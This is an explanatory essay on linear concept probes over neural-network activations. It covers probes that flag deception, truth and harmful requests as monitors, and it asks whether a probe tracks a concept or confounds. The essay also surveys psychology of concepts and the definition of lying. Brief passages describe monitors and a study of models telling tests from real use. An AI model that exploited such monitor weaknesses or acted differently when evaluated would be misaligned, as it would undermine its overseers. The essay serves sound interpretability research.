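# Do concept probes learned from examples capture the concept or surface features that go with it?

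## What a concept probe is and what its examples leave open

A concept probe is a small classifier trained on a neural network's internal activity to tell whether an input involves a given concept. The concept may be an everyday one, such as "car" or "striped", or one that matters for AI safety, such as "true", "deceptive" or "harmful request". Researchers supply examples with and without the concept, and the probe learns a direction in the network's activity that separates the two groups. The technique has moved from research into products such as Gemini, where Google uses probes to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues describe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). A probe that separates its examples well may have learned the concept, or something that happened to accompany the concept in those examples.

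### From examples to a score

A neural network processes its input in stages called layers. Each layer transforms a list of numbers from the layer before it and passes on a new list. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations, and one can treat them as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. These spaces are large. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses a round figure of 10,000 numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word) in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024.

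To build a linear probe for "car", a researcher runs photographs with and without cars through the network, leaving the network unchanged, and records the activations at one chosen layer. Each photograph is now a labeled point, and the researcher fits a flat boundary (a hyperplane) to separate the positive examples from the negative ones. The concept direction is the vector perpendicular to that boundary, pointing to the positive side. A simpler method, the difference of means, is to subtract the average of the negative activations from the average of the positive ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a study of whether models distinguish a test from real use, used this method to obtain its direction from only 16 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in a pair shared a task, but only one presented it as an evaluation.

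The probe then gives any new case a score:

s(z) = w·z + b

The list of activations for the new case is z, and the concept direction is w. The product w·z is the sum of each activation times the matching entry of w, and the constant b shifts the score so that the boundary falls at zero. For example, with three activations instead of thousands, if z = (2, 1, 3), w = (0.5, −1, 2) and b = −4, the score is 1 − 1 + 6 − 4 = 2. This is above zero, so the probe classifies the case as "car". Geometrically, w·z measures how far the case lies along the concept direction. A language model produces a separate list of activations for every token, so researchers either score a single token, often the last, or average the scores over all tokens.

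### How researchers judge a probe

The usual first check is held-out accuracy, which is the share of correct answers on examples from the same collection that the researcher kept out of training. Unlike accuracy, a second measure called AUROC doesn't depend on where the boundary is. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 1 is perfect ordering, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything below 0.5 means the probe has the order backwards. If three positive cases score 5, 4 and 2 and two negative cases score 3 and 0, the positive case scores higher in five of the six pairings, so the AUROC is 0.83.

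A probe can rank cases well and still be a poor detector, because a detector also needs a threshold for deciding which cases to flag. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that a threshold set on one dataset of harmful requests did not work well on another. On an independent set of prompts, its probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that merely sounded harmful.

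Transfer is a probe's performance on a kind of data absent from its training data, and it can be far worse than held-out accuracy. *False Sense of Security* (2025) trained probes for harmful requests on the activations of Gemma-3-4b-it, a small open model from Google. One probe scored 99.6% on new examples from the same source as its training data, but only 29.5% on HarmBench and 34.2% on AdvBench, two other collections of harmful requests.

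Steering is a different sort of test, in which the researcher adds the concept direction to the network's activations, or removes it, and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, did this with a truth direction while the language model LLaMA-2-13B judged simple statements about Spanish vocabulary. On their scale, 0 means the intervention had no effect, and 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. A difference-of-means direction computed from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85.

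### Where the method came from

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the idea to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on word embeddings (fixed lists of numbers representing words) to predict grammatical and semantic properties. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) applied the idea to image networks and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block of layers.

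Those probes predicted the classes that the network already had to recognise. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) extended the method to any concept that a user could illustrate. For example, a user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, then fits a linear classifier to tell them apart. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is a concept activation vector, or CAV, and researchers who study image models still use that name for a concept direction. Some of the paper's experiments used only 30 images from a search engine.

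A few years later, researchers studied truth and honesty in language models. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for a truth direction without labels, using the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) extracted directions for truthfulness, honesty and many other concepts, typically from 5 to 128 examples. It is less clear why a network trained to predict text should have a truth direction. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) offer one possible explanation in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, a model that separates true from false will predict the next words better. They reproduced the effect in a one-layer toy model.

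### Why more of the same examples do not help

Suppose a researcher photographs a thousand ordinary cars on streets and a thousand living rooms and kitchens. A direction for "car" separates the two sets, but so does a direction for "road", "outdoors" or "looks like a typical car". Only pictures that neither set contains can distinguish these directions.

| Picture | Car? | Road? | Outdoors? | Looks like a typical car? |
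|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family car on a street (in the positive set) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Living room (in the negative set) | no | no | no | no |
| Empty road | no | yes | yes | no |
| Mountain meadow | no | no | yes | no |
| Three-wheeled bubble car in a museum hall | yes | no | no | no |
| Full-size plaster model of a family car in a showroom | no | no | no | yes |

Adding ten thousand photographs from the same streets and rooms would not show whether the probe detects cars or outdoor scenes. The fitting procedure uses only activations and labels. If every picture with a car is outdoors and every picture without one is indoors, the labels for "car" and "outdoors" are identical, so the fitted w and b are too, however many pictures there are. Held-out accuracy can't distinguish the two concepts either, because the held-out pictures come from the same streets and rooms.

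Examples that show one concept without the other do help. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, note that no method can separate two perfectly correlated concepts without further assumptions, but that a couple of these examples can be enough in principle. In their experiments, they generated sentences with known properties and made pairs of properties, such as positive sentiment and scientific subject matter, occur together more and more often. Their probes tracked the right property steadily up to a correlation of 0.5 and got worse beyond it. Partial overlap therefore need not ruin a probe, but the car photographs are the extreme case of overlap.

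Results on language models are consistent with this. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) trained truth probes on many datasets at once and found that 10 examples from each worked about as well as 800. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, compared three concepts, each of which covers several kinds of conversation. For all three, about 7 to 11 generated examples of a given kind produced half of the improvement available on that kind. The concepts differed in how well a probe trained on one kind worked on the others. On real conversations, a probe for "high-stakes situation" trained on one kind reached an AUROC of 0.87 on the rest, while a probe for "the reply follows the user's instruction" reached 0.59, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Varied examples therefore help much more for some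 concepts than for others, and researchers have to measure how much they help for the concept they are studying.

The problem also occurs with real photographs. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) fitted directions in ResNet-50 for 148 kinds of object, each using 50 images with the object and 50 without. Their "car" direction responded to road and vegetation as well as wheels. Their "building" direction often responded to the upper corners of the image, which they suspect indicated that the picture was taken outdoors. The probes still averaged 81% on held-out images, but probes whose training images never showed the object did nearly as well.

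The problem is worse when examples are scarce. To fit n examples exactly, a probe needs a w and a b that satisfy n equations of the form w·z + b = y, where y is +1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones. With d activations there are d + 1 unknowns. When d is larger than n, the equations almost always have solutions, even if the labels are random. The layer that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues probed has about 100,000 activations (7 × 7 positions with 2,048 channels each), compared with 100 training images. All 148 concepts were perfectly separable on the training images, but this is expected with so many more activations than images and is no evidence that the network represents any of them.

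Kim and colleagues had warned that even a randomly chosen set of images yields a CAV. They therefore refitted each CAV many times, typically 500, against fresh random images and kept only those with consistent effects. Held-out data and repeated fitting filter out accidental patterns, which seldom recur from one sample to the next. But they don't filter out a road that appears behind every car, because it recurs in every sample.

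### What a direction may be tracking

Ideally, the direction tracks the concept itself, so that the bubble car in the museum scores high and the empty road scores low. But it may track only one component of the concept. For "car", that could be having wheels, and the probe would then respond to bicycles too. For "lie", it could be falsity. Zou and colleagues distinguish truthfulness, which means not asserting falsehoods, from honesty, which means asserting what one believes. A model that repeats an error it believes is honest but not truthful, and a probe for falsity would wrongly classify the error as a lie.

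Another possibility is that the probe captures typicality, or how good an example of its category a thing seems to be. Psychologists who study human concepts distinguish this from whether the thing belongs to the category at all. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by a direction for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes. A chief executive in a T-shirt is still a chief executive, but may well score lower on such a direction than one in a pinstripe suit.

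The last thing the probe might have learned is a confound, a surface feature that differs between the positive and negative examples and so predicts the label. Surface features, such as wording, format, length and scenery, may go with a concept without making anything an instance of it. Roads are a confound in the car photographs. In a set of lies, the confound could be an instruction to play a villain that appears in every positive prompt. Marks and Tegmark found a subtler case. For statements of the form "The city of X is in Y", truth and the probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave to the text correlated at 0.85, so a probe for likely text would look like a truth probe. Inserting "not" changed the correlation to −0.63, which let them distinguish the two. They could not distinguish truth from "commonly believed", because all their true statements were uncontroversial.

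The direction w can also be a mix of these possibilities. If it is 0.6 × (car) + 0.5 × (road) + 0.3 × (outdoors), for example, an ordinary car on a street raises the score through all three parts. *ICON decomposition* (2026) cites a collection of celebrity photographs in which beards and neckties appear almost only on men. The directions for "beard" and "necktie" were nearly the same.

### Present, read and used

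A successful probe may suggest three claims, each of which needs separate evidence. The weakest is that the activations contain information about the concept. This is nearly always true, since the information is already in the input. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that, under a mild assumption, a language model's representation of a sentence holds exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence does. Layers change how easy the information is to extract. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion with the raw code of an image file. The code holds more information, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only from the photograph.

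If a linear probe does well on held-out data, some feature that predicts the label can be read along a single direction in the model's activations. That feature could be the concept or a surface feature that goes with it in the examples. To claim that the probe reads the concept is to claim more, and the natural test is whether the probe transfers to well-chosen new cases, such as ones where the concept appears without the surface feature.

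The third claim is that the model uses what the probe reads. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed that a probe can accurately read information the model doesn't use. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense couldn't help with the task. Probes on one such network still told past from present with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing and 82.9% for probes on a network trained on mixed tenses. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word embeddings the networks started with.

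Some philosophers define representation partly by use. Under Harding's criterion, for example, a system represents a feature only if it uses the information to perform a given task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to single tasks makes claims about it less general. In practice, whether use matters depends on what the probe is for. A monitor that flags dangerous requests has to detect the right feature, whether or not the model acts on it. But the claim that a model answered falsely because it represented the answer as false also requires that the model used that representation.

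Steering provides evidence about that last claim, but it tests the researcher's chosen direction whether or not that direction tracks the concept. In the celebrity photographs, steering an image generator along the "necktie" direction also gave people moustaches.

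## What experiments on human concepts found

A probe for "car" may pick out cars, or only things that look like typical cars. Psychologists have studied the same difference in people since the early 1970s by asking them to sort things into categories and rate how good an example each thing is. Their experiments support four accounts of what people know when they know a concept. On the classical view, they know a definition, and on the prototype view, they know a summary of what members are usually like. On the exemplar view, they remember individual members and compare new things with them. On the theory view, a concept depends on beliefs about causes and explanations, such as what makes an animal a bird.

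### Definitions

On the classical view, concepts are definitions. A bachelor, for example, is anyone who is unmarried, adult and male, and no one else. Early experiments took this view for granted. Bruner and colleagues (1956) made up categories such as "all red triangles" and measured how quickly people discovered the rule, according to the entry on categorization in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. This showed that people can learn definitions, but it couldn't show that their everyday concepts are definitions, because the experimenters had supplied the rules.

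Definitions of everyday concepts are hard to find. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, point out that even defining "bachelor" as an unmarried man leaves doubtful cases, such as the Pope or a man who has lived with his partner for years without marrying. Philosophers defined knowledge as justified true belief until Edmund Gettier challenged the definition in 1963. Dozens of papers later, they still haven't agreed on a replacement, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005).

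In a 1974 experiment that Laurence and Margolis describe, Walter Kintsch tested whether people use definitions when they understand words. People listened to sentences for their meaning and signalled when they heard a particular speech sound. Earlier work had found that they respond more slowly when the sound follows a rare word, presumably because the rare word takes more effort. If "convince" means "cause to believe", it should slow people down more than "believe" does, because its definition contains "believe" and something more. Kintsch found no difference for pairs like this. This suggests that people don't work through definitions as they listen, but it isn't decisive, since they might handle a familiar definition as a single unit.

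### Typicality and prototypes

People find it easy to rank members of a category by how good an example each one is, although no member should be a better example than another if they all meet the same conditions. When Eleanor Rosch (1973) asked people to rate fruits from 1 (best) to 7, apples averaged 1.3, strawberries 2.3, figs 4.7 and olives 6.2. People also classify typical members faster and with fewer errors. For example, they confirm that an apple is a fruit faster than they confirm that a pomegranate is.

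In *Family resemblances* (1975), Rosch and Mervis investigated where typicality ratings come from. They had people list the properties of various members of a category. People rated members as more typical when they shared more properties with other members. This is the core of the prototype view, on which a concept is a summary of common properties and a thing belongs if it has enough of them. No single property is necessary, which would explain why definitions are so hard to find. Linguists later applied the same idea to the word "lie".

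One way to calculate how well a thing matches a prototype is to use a rule Amos Tversky proposed in 1977. In its simplest form, you count the properties the thing and the prototype share, then subtract the number that only one of them has. Laurence and Margolis give an example with six properties of typical birds: flying, singing, laying eggs, being small, nesting in trees and eating insects. A robin has all six, so it scores 6. They credit a chicken with only one, laying eggs, so it scores 1 − 5 = −4.

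The same example shows how a prototype can go wrong. A bat flies, is small and often eats insects but lacks the other three properties, so it scores 3 − 3 = 0, higher than the chicken. Any threshold low enough to include the chicken, an atypical bird, would also include the bat, which only resembles a bird. Adding a property such as having feathers would help if it had enough weight.

McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, tested whether everyday categories have sharp boundaries. Thirty students saw 540 pairs, such as "apple" and "fruit", and said yes or no to whether the first belonged to the second. They judged every pair again in a second session. A separate group of 24 rated typicality. The students agreed with each other, and with their own earlier answers, about typical members, such as a chair for furniture, and about unrelated things, such as a cucumber. On pairs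 of intermediate typicality, such as bookends and furniture, they disagreed with each other and often changed their answers. McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories are fuzzy sets, with no clear line between members and nonmembers.

Hampton's *Similarity and Categorization* uses medicine to illustrate another source of hesitation. When doctors know a disease only as a cluster of symptoms, a borderline case is one that partly fits the cluster, and no further test would settle it. Once they have found the cause, a case is borderline only if the test for that cause gives an unclear result. The students' wavering could reflect either kind of uncertainty. People who label examples for a probe face the same difficulty, because two careful labelers can disagree about a borderline case, and one labeler can judge it differently a month later.

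### Remembered examples

A summary saves memory because a single description can cover all birds, with no separate entries for robins, chickens or a pet canary (Smith and Medin, 1981). Posner and Keele (1968) seemed to show that people form such summaries. They started with patterns of dots, such as a triangle, and made distortions of each pattern by moving every dot at random. People learned to sort the distortions without ever seeing the originals. Afterwards they sorted the originals more accurately than new distortions, and only slightly less accurately than the distortions they had studied.

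The same result can arise without a summary. In the context model of Medin and Schaffer (1978), which launched the exemplar view as a mathematical theory, a person stores the members they have met and compares a new thing with each one. Every feature contributes a factor of 1 if the two things match on it, and a number between 0 and 1 if they don't. The similarity of the two things is the product of these factors:

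S(x, y) = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

The chance that a person puts x in category A rather than category B is A's share of the total similarity:

P(A) = (sum of S(x, y) over stored members of A) / (sum of S(x, y) over stored members of A and B)

Because the factors multiply, close matches count heavily. If each mismatch contributes a factor of 0.2, a stored item that differs from x on one feature has a similarity of 0.2, and an item that differs on two features has a similarity of 0.04. Five items that differ on two features therefore have the same total similarity as one item that differs on one.

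Medin and Schaffer used this property to test the exemplar view against the prototype view. Their items had four features, each with a value of 1 or 0. Category A contained 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101 and 0111, and category B contained 1100, 0110, 0001 and 0000. The most common value of every feature in A is 1, so the prototype of A is 1111. The item 1110 shares three features with it and 1010 shares only two, so on the prototype view 1110 should be easier to learn. But 1010 differs by one feature from two other members of A and no members of B, whereas 1110 differs by one feature from one other member of A and two members of B. With a factor of 0.2, the context model puts 1010 in category A 92% of the time, compared with 76% for 1110. People found 1010 easier to learn, as the context model predicts.

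The model can also account for Posner and Keele's result. The prototype 1111 is one feature away from four of the five members of A, and by the same calculation the model puts it in A 90% of the time, although it isn't among the stored items. People can therefore classify a prototype accurately without having seen or computed it.

Robert Nosofsky's generalized context model (1986) extends the idea to features that vary by degree, such as size. It first computes a distance between two things and then turns the distance into a similarity:

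d(x, y) = w₁|x₁ − y₁| + … + wₙ|xₙ − yₙ|

S(x, y) = e^(−c·d(x, y))

The weights w represent how much attention a person pays to each feature, and c sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. If features have only two values, a mismatch on feature k multiplies the similarity by e^(−c·wₖ), so the context model is a special case. The weights can change between tasks, so a person can use the same memories to sort by colour in one task and by size in another.

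According to the encyclopedia entry on categorization, people tend to classify and recognize studied items more accurately than the unseen prototype. This difference wouldn't appear if people stored only a summary of the category, so memories of particular items seem to influence their judgements, though people could store a summary as well.

### Better and worse odd numbers

If graded ratings come from prototypes, they should disappear for concepts with exact definitions. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983) tested this in *What some concepts might not be*, using four categories from the earlier research (sport, vehicle, fruit and vegetable) and four well-defined ones (odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure).

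In their first experiment, Armstrong and colleagues repeated Rosch's rating task. People gave graded ratings in the well-defined categories too, and ranked 8, for instance, as a better example of an even number than 34. In the second experiment, people were faster to confirm that an item belonged to a category when it was a better example, in both kinds of category. In the third, the researchers asked new people whether membership is a matter of degree. Everyone answered that "even number" is all-or-none, and many gave the same answer for categories such as fruit. These people still gave graded ratings when they then rated the examples.

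Graded responses do not show that a concept is a prototype, because people's ratings and response times follow the same graded pattern for concepts whose definitions they can recite. The context model also produces graded responses from stored examples, without a prototype. A linear probe gives graded scores whatever it has learned, so a smooth ranking from clear cases to doubtful ones is not evidence that it has learned membership rather than typicality.

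People may still have a prototype of an even number. Laurence and Margolis suggest that typicality ratings reflect the usual signs of a category, which people can use without believing that those signs make something a member. Armstrong and colleagues outline a similar dual theory, in which a concept has a core that determines membership and a separate procedure for identifying members quickly. For gender, other supporters of the theory put clothing, hair and voice in the identification procedure and sexual organs in the core. The theory fits the results on numbers well, but it leaves open what the core of most everyday concepts contains. If the core contains a definition, the theory faces the old problem that such definitions are hard to find.

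The two are also less separate than the dual theory suggests. *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms* (Lupyan, 2013) found that some educated adults classify 798 as odd, and that people often don't count figures with three unequal sides as triangles. They made these errors even without time pressure and when they could state the full definition. A sizeable minority believed that 400 is more even than 798. Typicality can therefore distort judgements of category membership. But 798 is still even by definition, so the definition can be used to correct people who misapply it.

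For everyday categories, Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, explains both kinds of judgement without a separate core. On his threshold model, typicality T and degree of membership M are two functions of a single quantity, the thing's similarity to the concept:

T = t(similarity)

M = m(similarity)

In Hampton's model, typicality keeps rising as an item's similarity to the concept's prototype rises. Degree of membership stays near 0 for dissimilar items, climbs through a borderline region and then levels off near 1. Robins and penguins are both past the borderline region, so they are fully birds even though robins are more typical. The model does not extend to odd numbers, because a number's resemblance to typical odd numbers does not affect whether it is odd. Hampton accepts that concepts with explicit definitions work differently.

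### Causes and explanations

Supporters of the theory view doubt that similarity can explain everyday categories either. Murphy and Medin (1985) argued that similarity is too loose a notion, since any two things are alike in countless ways and something has to determine which ways matter. Birds have eyes, feet and skin as reliably as wings, beaks and feathers, but people associate only the last three with being a bird, perhaps partly because these set birds apart from other animals. On the theory view, people also understand how features depend on each other, for example that birds need wings to fly.

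Murphy and Medin also argued that people categorize a thing by finding the concept that best explains it. Someone who sees a party guest jump into a swimming pool fully clothed may conclude that the guest is drunk. Few people would list jumping into pools as typical of drunk people, but drunkenness would explain the jump.

Diseases show why causes can matter more than appearances. Fever and skin eruptions are the familiar signs of smallpox, but a person could have these signs without the disease, or the reverse. Laurence and Margolis add that people once blamed smallpox on evil spirits. These people were wrong about smallpox, rather than right about some other illness, so their concept must have referred to the same disease as the modern one. A summary of their beliefs about smallpox would not have picked out that disease. This is a problem for the theory view as well as the prototype view,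 because their theory of the disease was wrong too.

Frank Keil (1989) studied whether children classify things by more than their appearance. Children reliably say that an animal born a skunk is still a skunk after it comes to look and behave like a cat, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on concepts. The transformed animal is an atypical skunk and a cat lookalike. Children who answer this way seem to assume that something hidden makes an animal a skunk and normally causes its appearance. Keil thought that children's first concepts rest on similarity and that more theory-like concepts replace them as children get older.

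Lance Rips (1989) looked for cases where adults judge an object to be more similar to one category but more likely to belong to another. He had people estimate the size of a US quarter, which they put at about one inch across, and of the smallest pizza, which they put at five. He then asked them which of the two a round object three inches across, halfway between their estimates, was more likely to be, and 63% chose the pizza. Another group judged similarity instead, and 69% found the object more similar to the quarter. People know that quarters come in one official size while pizzas vary, so they can rule out a three-inch quarter however similar the object seems to one.

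Rips found a similar result with a story about a birdlike creature that a chemical accident turned into something like an insect. People rated it as more similar to an insect but more likely to be a bird. If they had judged membership only by similarity, they would have rated it more likely to be an insect.

### The defence of similarity

Smith and Sloman (1994) repeated the experiment with the disc and found the split only when they asked people to talk aloud as they chose, as Rips had done. When people talked aloud, 67% put the object in the variable category (the pizza, in this example), but only 50% judged it more similar to that category. Rips's similarity judgements had favoured the quarter, which would make his split larger, but Hampton describes them as about equal. Having to explain a choice may prompt people to look for a rule that they would not otherwise use.

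Smith and Sloman also tried describing the object as silver-coloured, which is typical of quarters but doesn't make a pizza-sized coin any more possible. Adding this surface feature reversed the judgement of membership: 77% called the object a quarter, and 74% judged it more similar to one. But being silver may be as essential to a quarter as its size, in which case people were weighing two essential features against each other. The result from the bird story was fragile too. Estes and Hampton (2002) found the split only when the same people made both kinds of judgement, and even then in fewer than 30% of them.

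Hampton also objects more broadly that Rips's cases are peculiar. The disc has no property except its size, and people learn nothing about the transformed creature's organs or genes. The tasks also assume that the thing must belong to one category or the other, but on the prototype view some things are borderline, and no further fact would settle which category they belong to.

His own experiments were meant to show that surface features matter only when the defining features leave room for doubt. He could not show this, because surface features kept influencing people even when the defining features were clearly present or absent, despite four rounds of improved materials and instructions. In one description, the offspring of two zebras ate a special experimental diet during development and came to look and behave like a uniformly brown horse. Only a third of people agreed that it was really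 a zebra. This is hard to reconcile with the children who insisted that a skunk remains a skunk. The zebra's diet may have suggested a change deeper than appearance, but the result shows that people don't always classify animals by ancestry.

Hampton then tested everyday categories, using the published data of McCloskey and Glucksberg. If membership depends on similarity alone, the share of people who accept an item as a member should rise steadily with its typicality. It did so almost perfectly for sports, but there were many exceptions for fish. In *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, Hampton used further ratings to link the exceptions to several causes. People rated unfamiliar animals such as lampreys as less typical than would be expected from how often they were accepted as members. People rejected orange juice as a fruit more often than its typicality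 predicted, probably because it is associated with fruit without being one.

Other exceptions favour the theory view. For example, whales resemble fish but technically aren't fish, and tomatoes are fruit only in a technical sense. People took more account of such technical facts when answering yes or no to whether something belonged to a category than when rating how typical it was. This effect appeared for the four biological categories but not for the five artifact categories, such as furniture and vehicles, where people have no comparable scientific classification to rely on.

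Hampton can explain these results because he counts more than appearance as similarity. A whale resembles other mammals in having lungs and warm blood. Two mushrooms may look alike though only one is poisonous, and a cook will give great weight to any small difference that predicts which one it is. This reply weakens the contrast between the two views. If any property can count towards similarity with any weight, similarity can fit almost every judgement, and the choice of weights still needs explaining. The theory view explains it by proposing that people give weight to properties they believe to be causes. Hampton's evidence still shows that, in practice, people often give weight to appearances that are irrelevant according to their own theories.

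### Typicality in context

If each concept had a single prototype, its members would also have a fixed order from typical to atypical. Medin and Shoben (1988), in *Context and Structure in Conceptual Combination*, showed that the order can reverse. People judged small spoons more typical than large ones, but among wooden spoons they judged the large ones more typical. The leading model at the time could not produce this reversal, because adding "wooden" to "spoon" changed only the entry for material, so small spoons should still have been judged more typical. People evidently know that size and material are related, since wooden spoons are usually for cooking.

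Medin and Shoben found that how similar two properties seem also depends on the concept they are applied to. People judged grey to be closer to white than to black for hair, but closer to black for clouds. A plausible reason is that white and grey hair are both signs of age, whereas grey and black clouds are both signs of rain. A property can also matter more to one concept than to another that shares it. People considered being curved more important for a boomerang than for a banana.

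Even one sentence can change which members of a category come to mind. In an experiment by Roth and Shoben (1983), people read a sentence about a bird and then read that Mary was very fond of ducks. They read about the ducks fastest if the bird had been swimming, more slowly if Mary had watched it all day, and most slowly if it had been on a telephone wire. They read about typical birds faster than atypical ones only after the neutral sentence, in which Mary watched the bird.

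Typicality ratings also depend on the point of view people take. Barsalou and Sewell (1984) asked American undergraduates to rate typicality as a French person, a Chinese person, a business person or a hippie might. Students who took the same point of view agreed with each other, but students who took different ones agreed little. The ratings show only how Americans imagined these groups would answer, but they do establish that the same people can order the same category quite differently when asked to.

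Whether a probe's training examples are typical therefore always depends on the setting. For instance, a researcher who collects typical examples of deception is choosing what is typical from one point of view and in one kind of conversation. Cases that seem atypical in that setting may be common where the probe will be used.

### Several structures for one concept

Psychologists have not settled on one of the four views. According to the encyclopedia entry on concepts, they gradually came to accept that prototypes, exemplars and theories all play a part, and that the same person uses different structures on different occasions, even when thinking about the same thing. Someone who thinks about flu may picture a runny nose, remember a particular bad winter, or reason that a virus causes the symptoms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal that people use prototypes for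 quick judgements and theories for considered ones. This would explain why Rips's split appeared when people had to talk through their choices and faded when they didn't.

Philosophers disagree about how to count the resulting concepts. On the account that Laurence and Margolis favour, a person has one concept of a cat, which links to a prototype, a theory and other information. The concept refers to cats because of how it is causally connected to them, so a person can be wrong about cats and still be thinking about them. Daniel Weiskopf (2009) counts each structure as a separate concept, so a person has several concepts of a cat. His account has difficulty explaining why a prototype and a theory are both concepts of a cat when the prototype may exclude very unusual cats that the theory includes.

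Edouard Machery (2009) argued that psychologists should give up the term "concept" and talk about prototypes, exemplars and theories separately. He held that concepts, if they exist, must form a natural kind, meaning a group whose members share many discoverable properties beyond those used to pick out the group. Prototypes, exemplars and theories all store knowledge that people use to sort things and draw inferences, but Machery thought they had too little else in common to form a natural kind.

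Some critics of the argument reply that his standard for natural kinds is too strict and would exclude kinds that other sciences use without trouble. Others accept the standard and argue that concepts meet it. A third response, in the encyclopedia entry on concepts, is to distinguish the mental representation that refers to cats from the varied information a person uses to recognize cats and reason about them, since the word "concept" covers both. On this proposal, a person's prototype of a cat could change completely without changing which animals are cats.

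## Writing down what counts as a lie before collecting examples

People recognize most lies easily, but they disagree about unusual cases and find it hard to say what makes something a lie. A lie probe learns from whatever the researcher has labeled as a lie, so researchers need to write down which features a lie must have before they label anything. Linguists and philosophers have already done much of this work.

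### Three elements in eight stories

The linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay (1981) proposed that a typical lie has three elements: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive. They wrote eight stories, one for each combination of these elements, and asked speakers of American English whether the character had lied. *A Cross-Cultural Investigation of the Conception of Lie* (Adha, 2023) repeated the experiment with adapted stories in four other languages.

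People answered "a lie", "not a lie" or "can't say", then rated how sure they were that most others would agree. The two answers were combined into a score from 1 (very sure it is not a lie) to 7 (very sure it is), with 4 for "can't say". The table shows the average scores for three of the languages.

| Story | False? | Believed false? | Meant to deceive? | English | Indonesian | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
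| Moe eats a cake and denies it | yes | yes | yes | 6.96 | 6.89 | 6.42 |
| A girl says she is sick to avoid a test, and turns out to have measles | no | yes | yes | 5.16 | 3.27 | 5.45 |
| A guest politely praises a dismal party | yes | yes | no | 4.70 | 5.25 | 4.42 |
| A fan with match tickets calls in sick, not expecting his boss to believe it, and turns out to have food poisoning | no | yes | no | 4.61 | 1.63 | 2.57 |
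| A boy hides a trip to the pool hall by saying he is going past the candy store, which has moved | yes | no | yes | 3.66 | 5.05 | 5.56 |
| Mary hides a date with her ex-boyfriend by saying, truthfully, that he has been ill for two weeks | no | no | yes | 3.48 | 3.22 | 3.26 |
| A nurse confuses two patients' charts and names the wrong operation | yes | no | no | 2.97 | 4.59 | 5.44 |
| A golfer correctly says who stepped on a ball | no | no | no | 1.06 | 1.24 | 1.90 |

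One way to measure an element's importance is to subtract the average score of the four stories that lack it from the average of the four that have it. For the English speakers, the difference is 2.6 points for believing the statement false, 1.5 for intending to deceive and 1.0 for actual falsity. Coleman and Kay found the same order by comparing pairs of stories. They could separate the elements only because their stories included unusual combinations. In ordinary lies all three elements occur together, like the cars and roads in the street photographs.

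The scores don't show whether "lie" has a definition, since people also rate some odd numbers as better examples than others, even though "odd number" has an exact definition. The stories also differ in more ways than the three elements. For instance, the polite guest and the girl avoiding a test have different motives, and people may be judging them partly on those.

Adha's Indonesian and Chinese respondents ranked actual falsity first. By the same calculation, falsity adds 3.1 points for the Indonesian speakers and 2.2 for the Mandarin speakers, while believing the statement false adds only 0.7 for either group. The difference is clearest for the nurse's honest mistake, which scored 2.97 in English and 5.44 in Mandarin. Hungarian and Russian respondents ranked belief first, as the Americans had.

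The translated words may not mean exactly what "lie" means. Adha cites an Indonesian dictionary that defines *bohong*, the word used in the study, as not matching the facts, with no mention of what the speaker believes. Sweetser (2012), in *The definition of lie*, traces the meaning of the English word to cultural models of how people exchange information, an explanation close to the theory view. A researcher who asks people in several countries to "mark the lies" may therefore get labels for different concepts. Asking about each element separately is safer.

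### Whether a lie has to be false

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) identifies the most widely accepted definition in philosophy: to lie is to tell someone something you believe is false, intending them to believe it. The statement can be true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in a cemetery. He believes this is false, but the comrade happens to be there. The prisoner lied under this definition, but someone who sincerely passes on false information is not lying.

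Some philosophers add that a lie must be false. Others drop the requirement of an intention to deceive, because a frightened witness can lie in court without expecting anyone to believe the testimony. The standard definition excludes the polite guest's remark if he doesn't mean his hostess to believe it, but Coleman and Kay's respondents leaned slightly towards calling it a lie.

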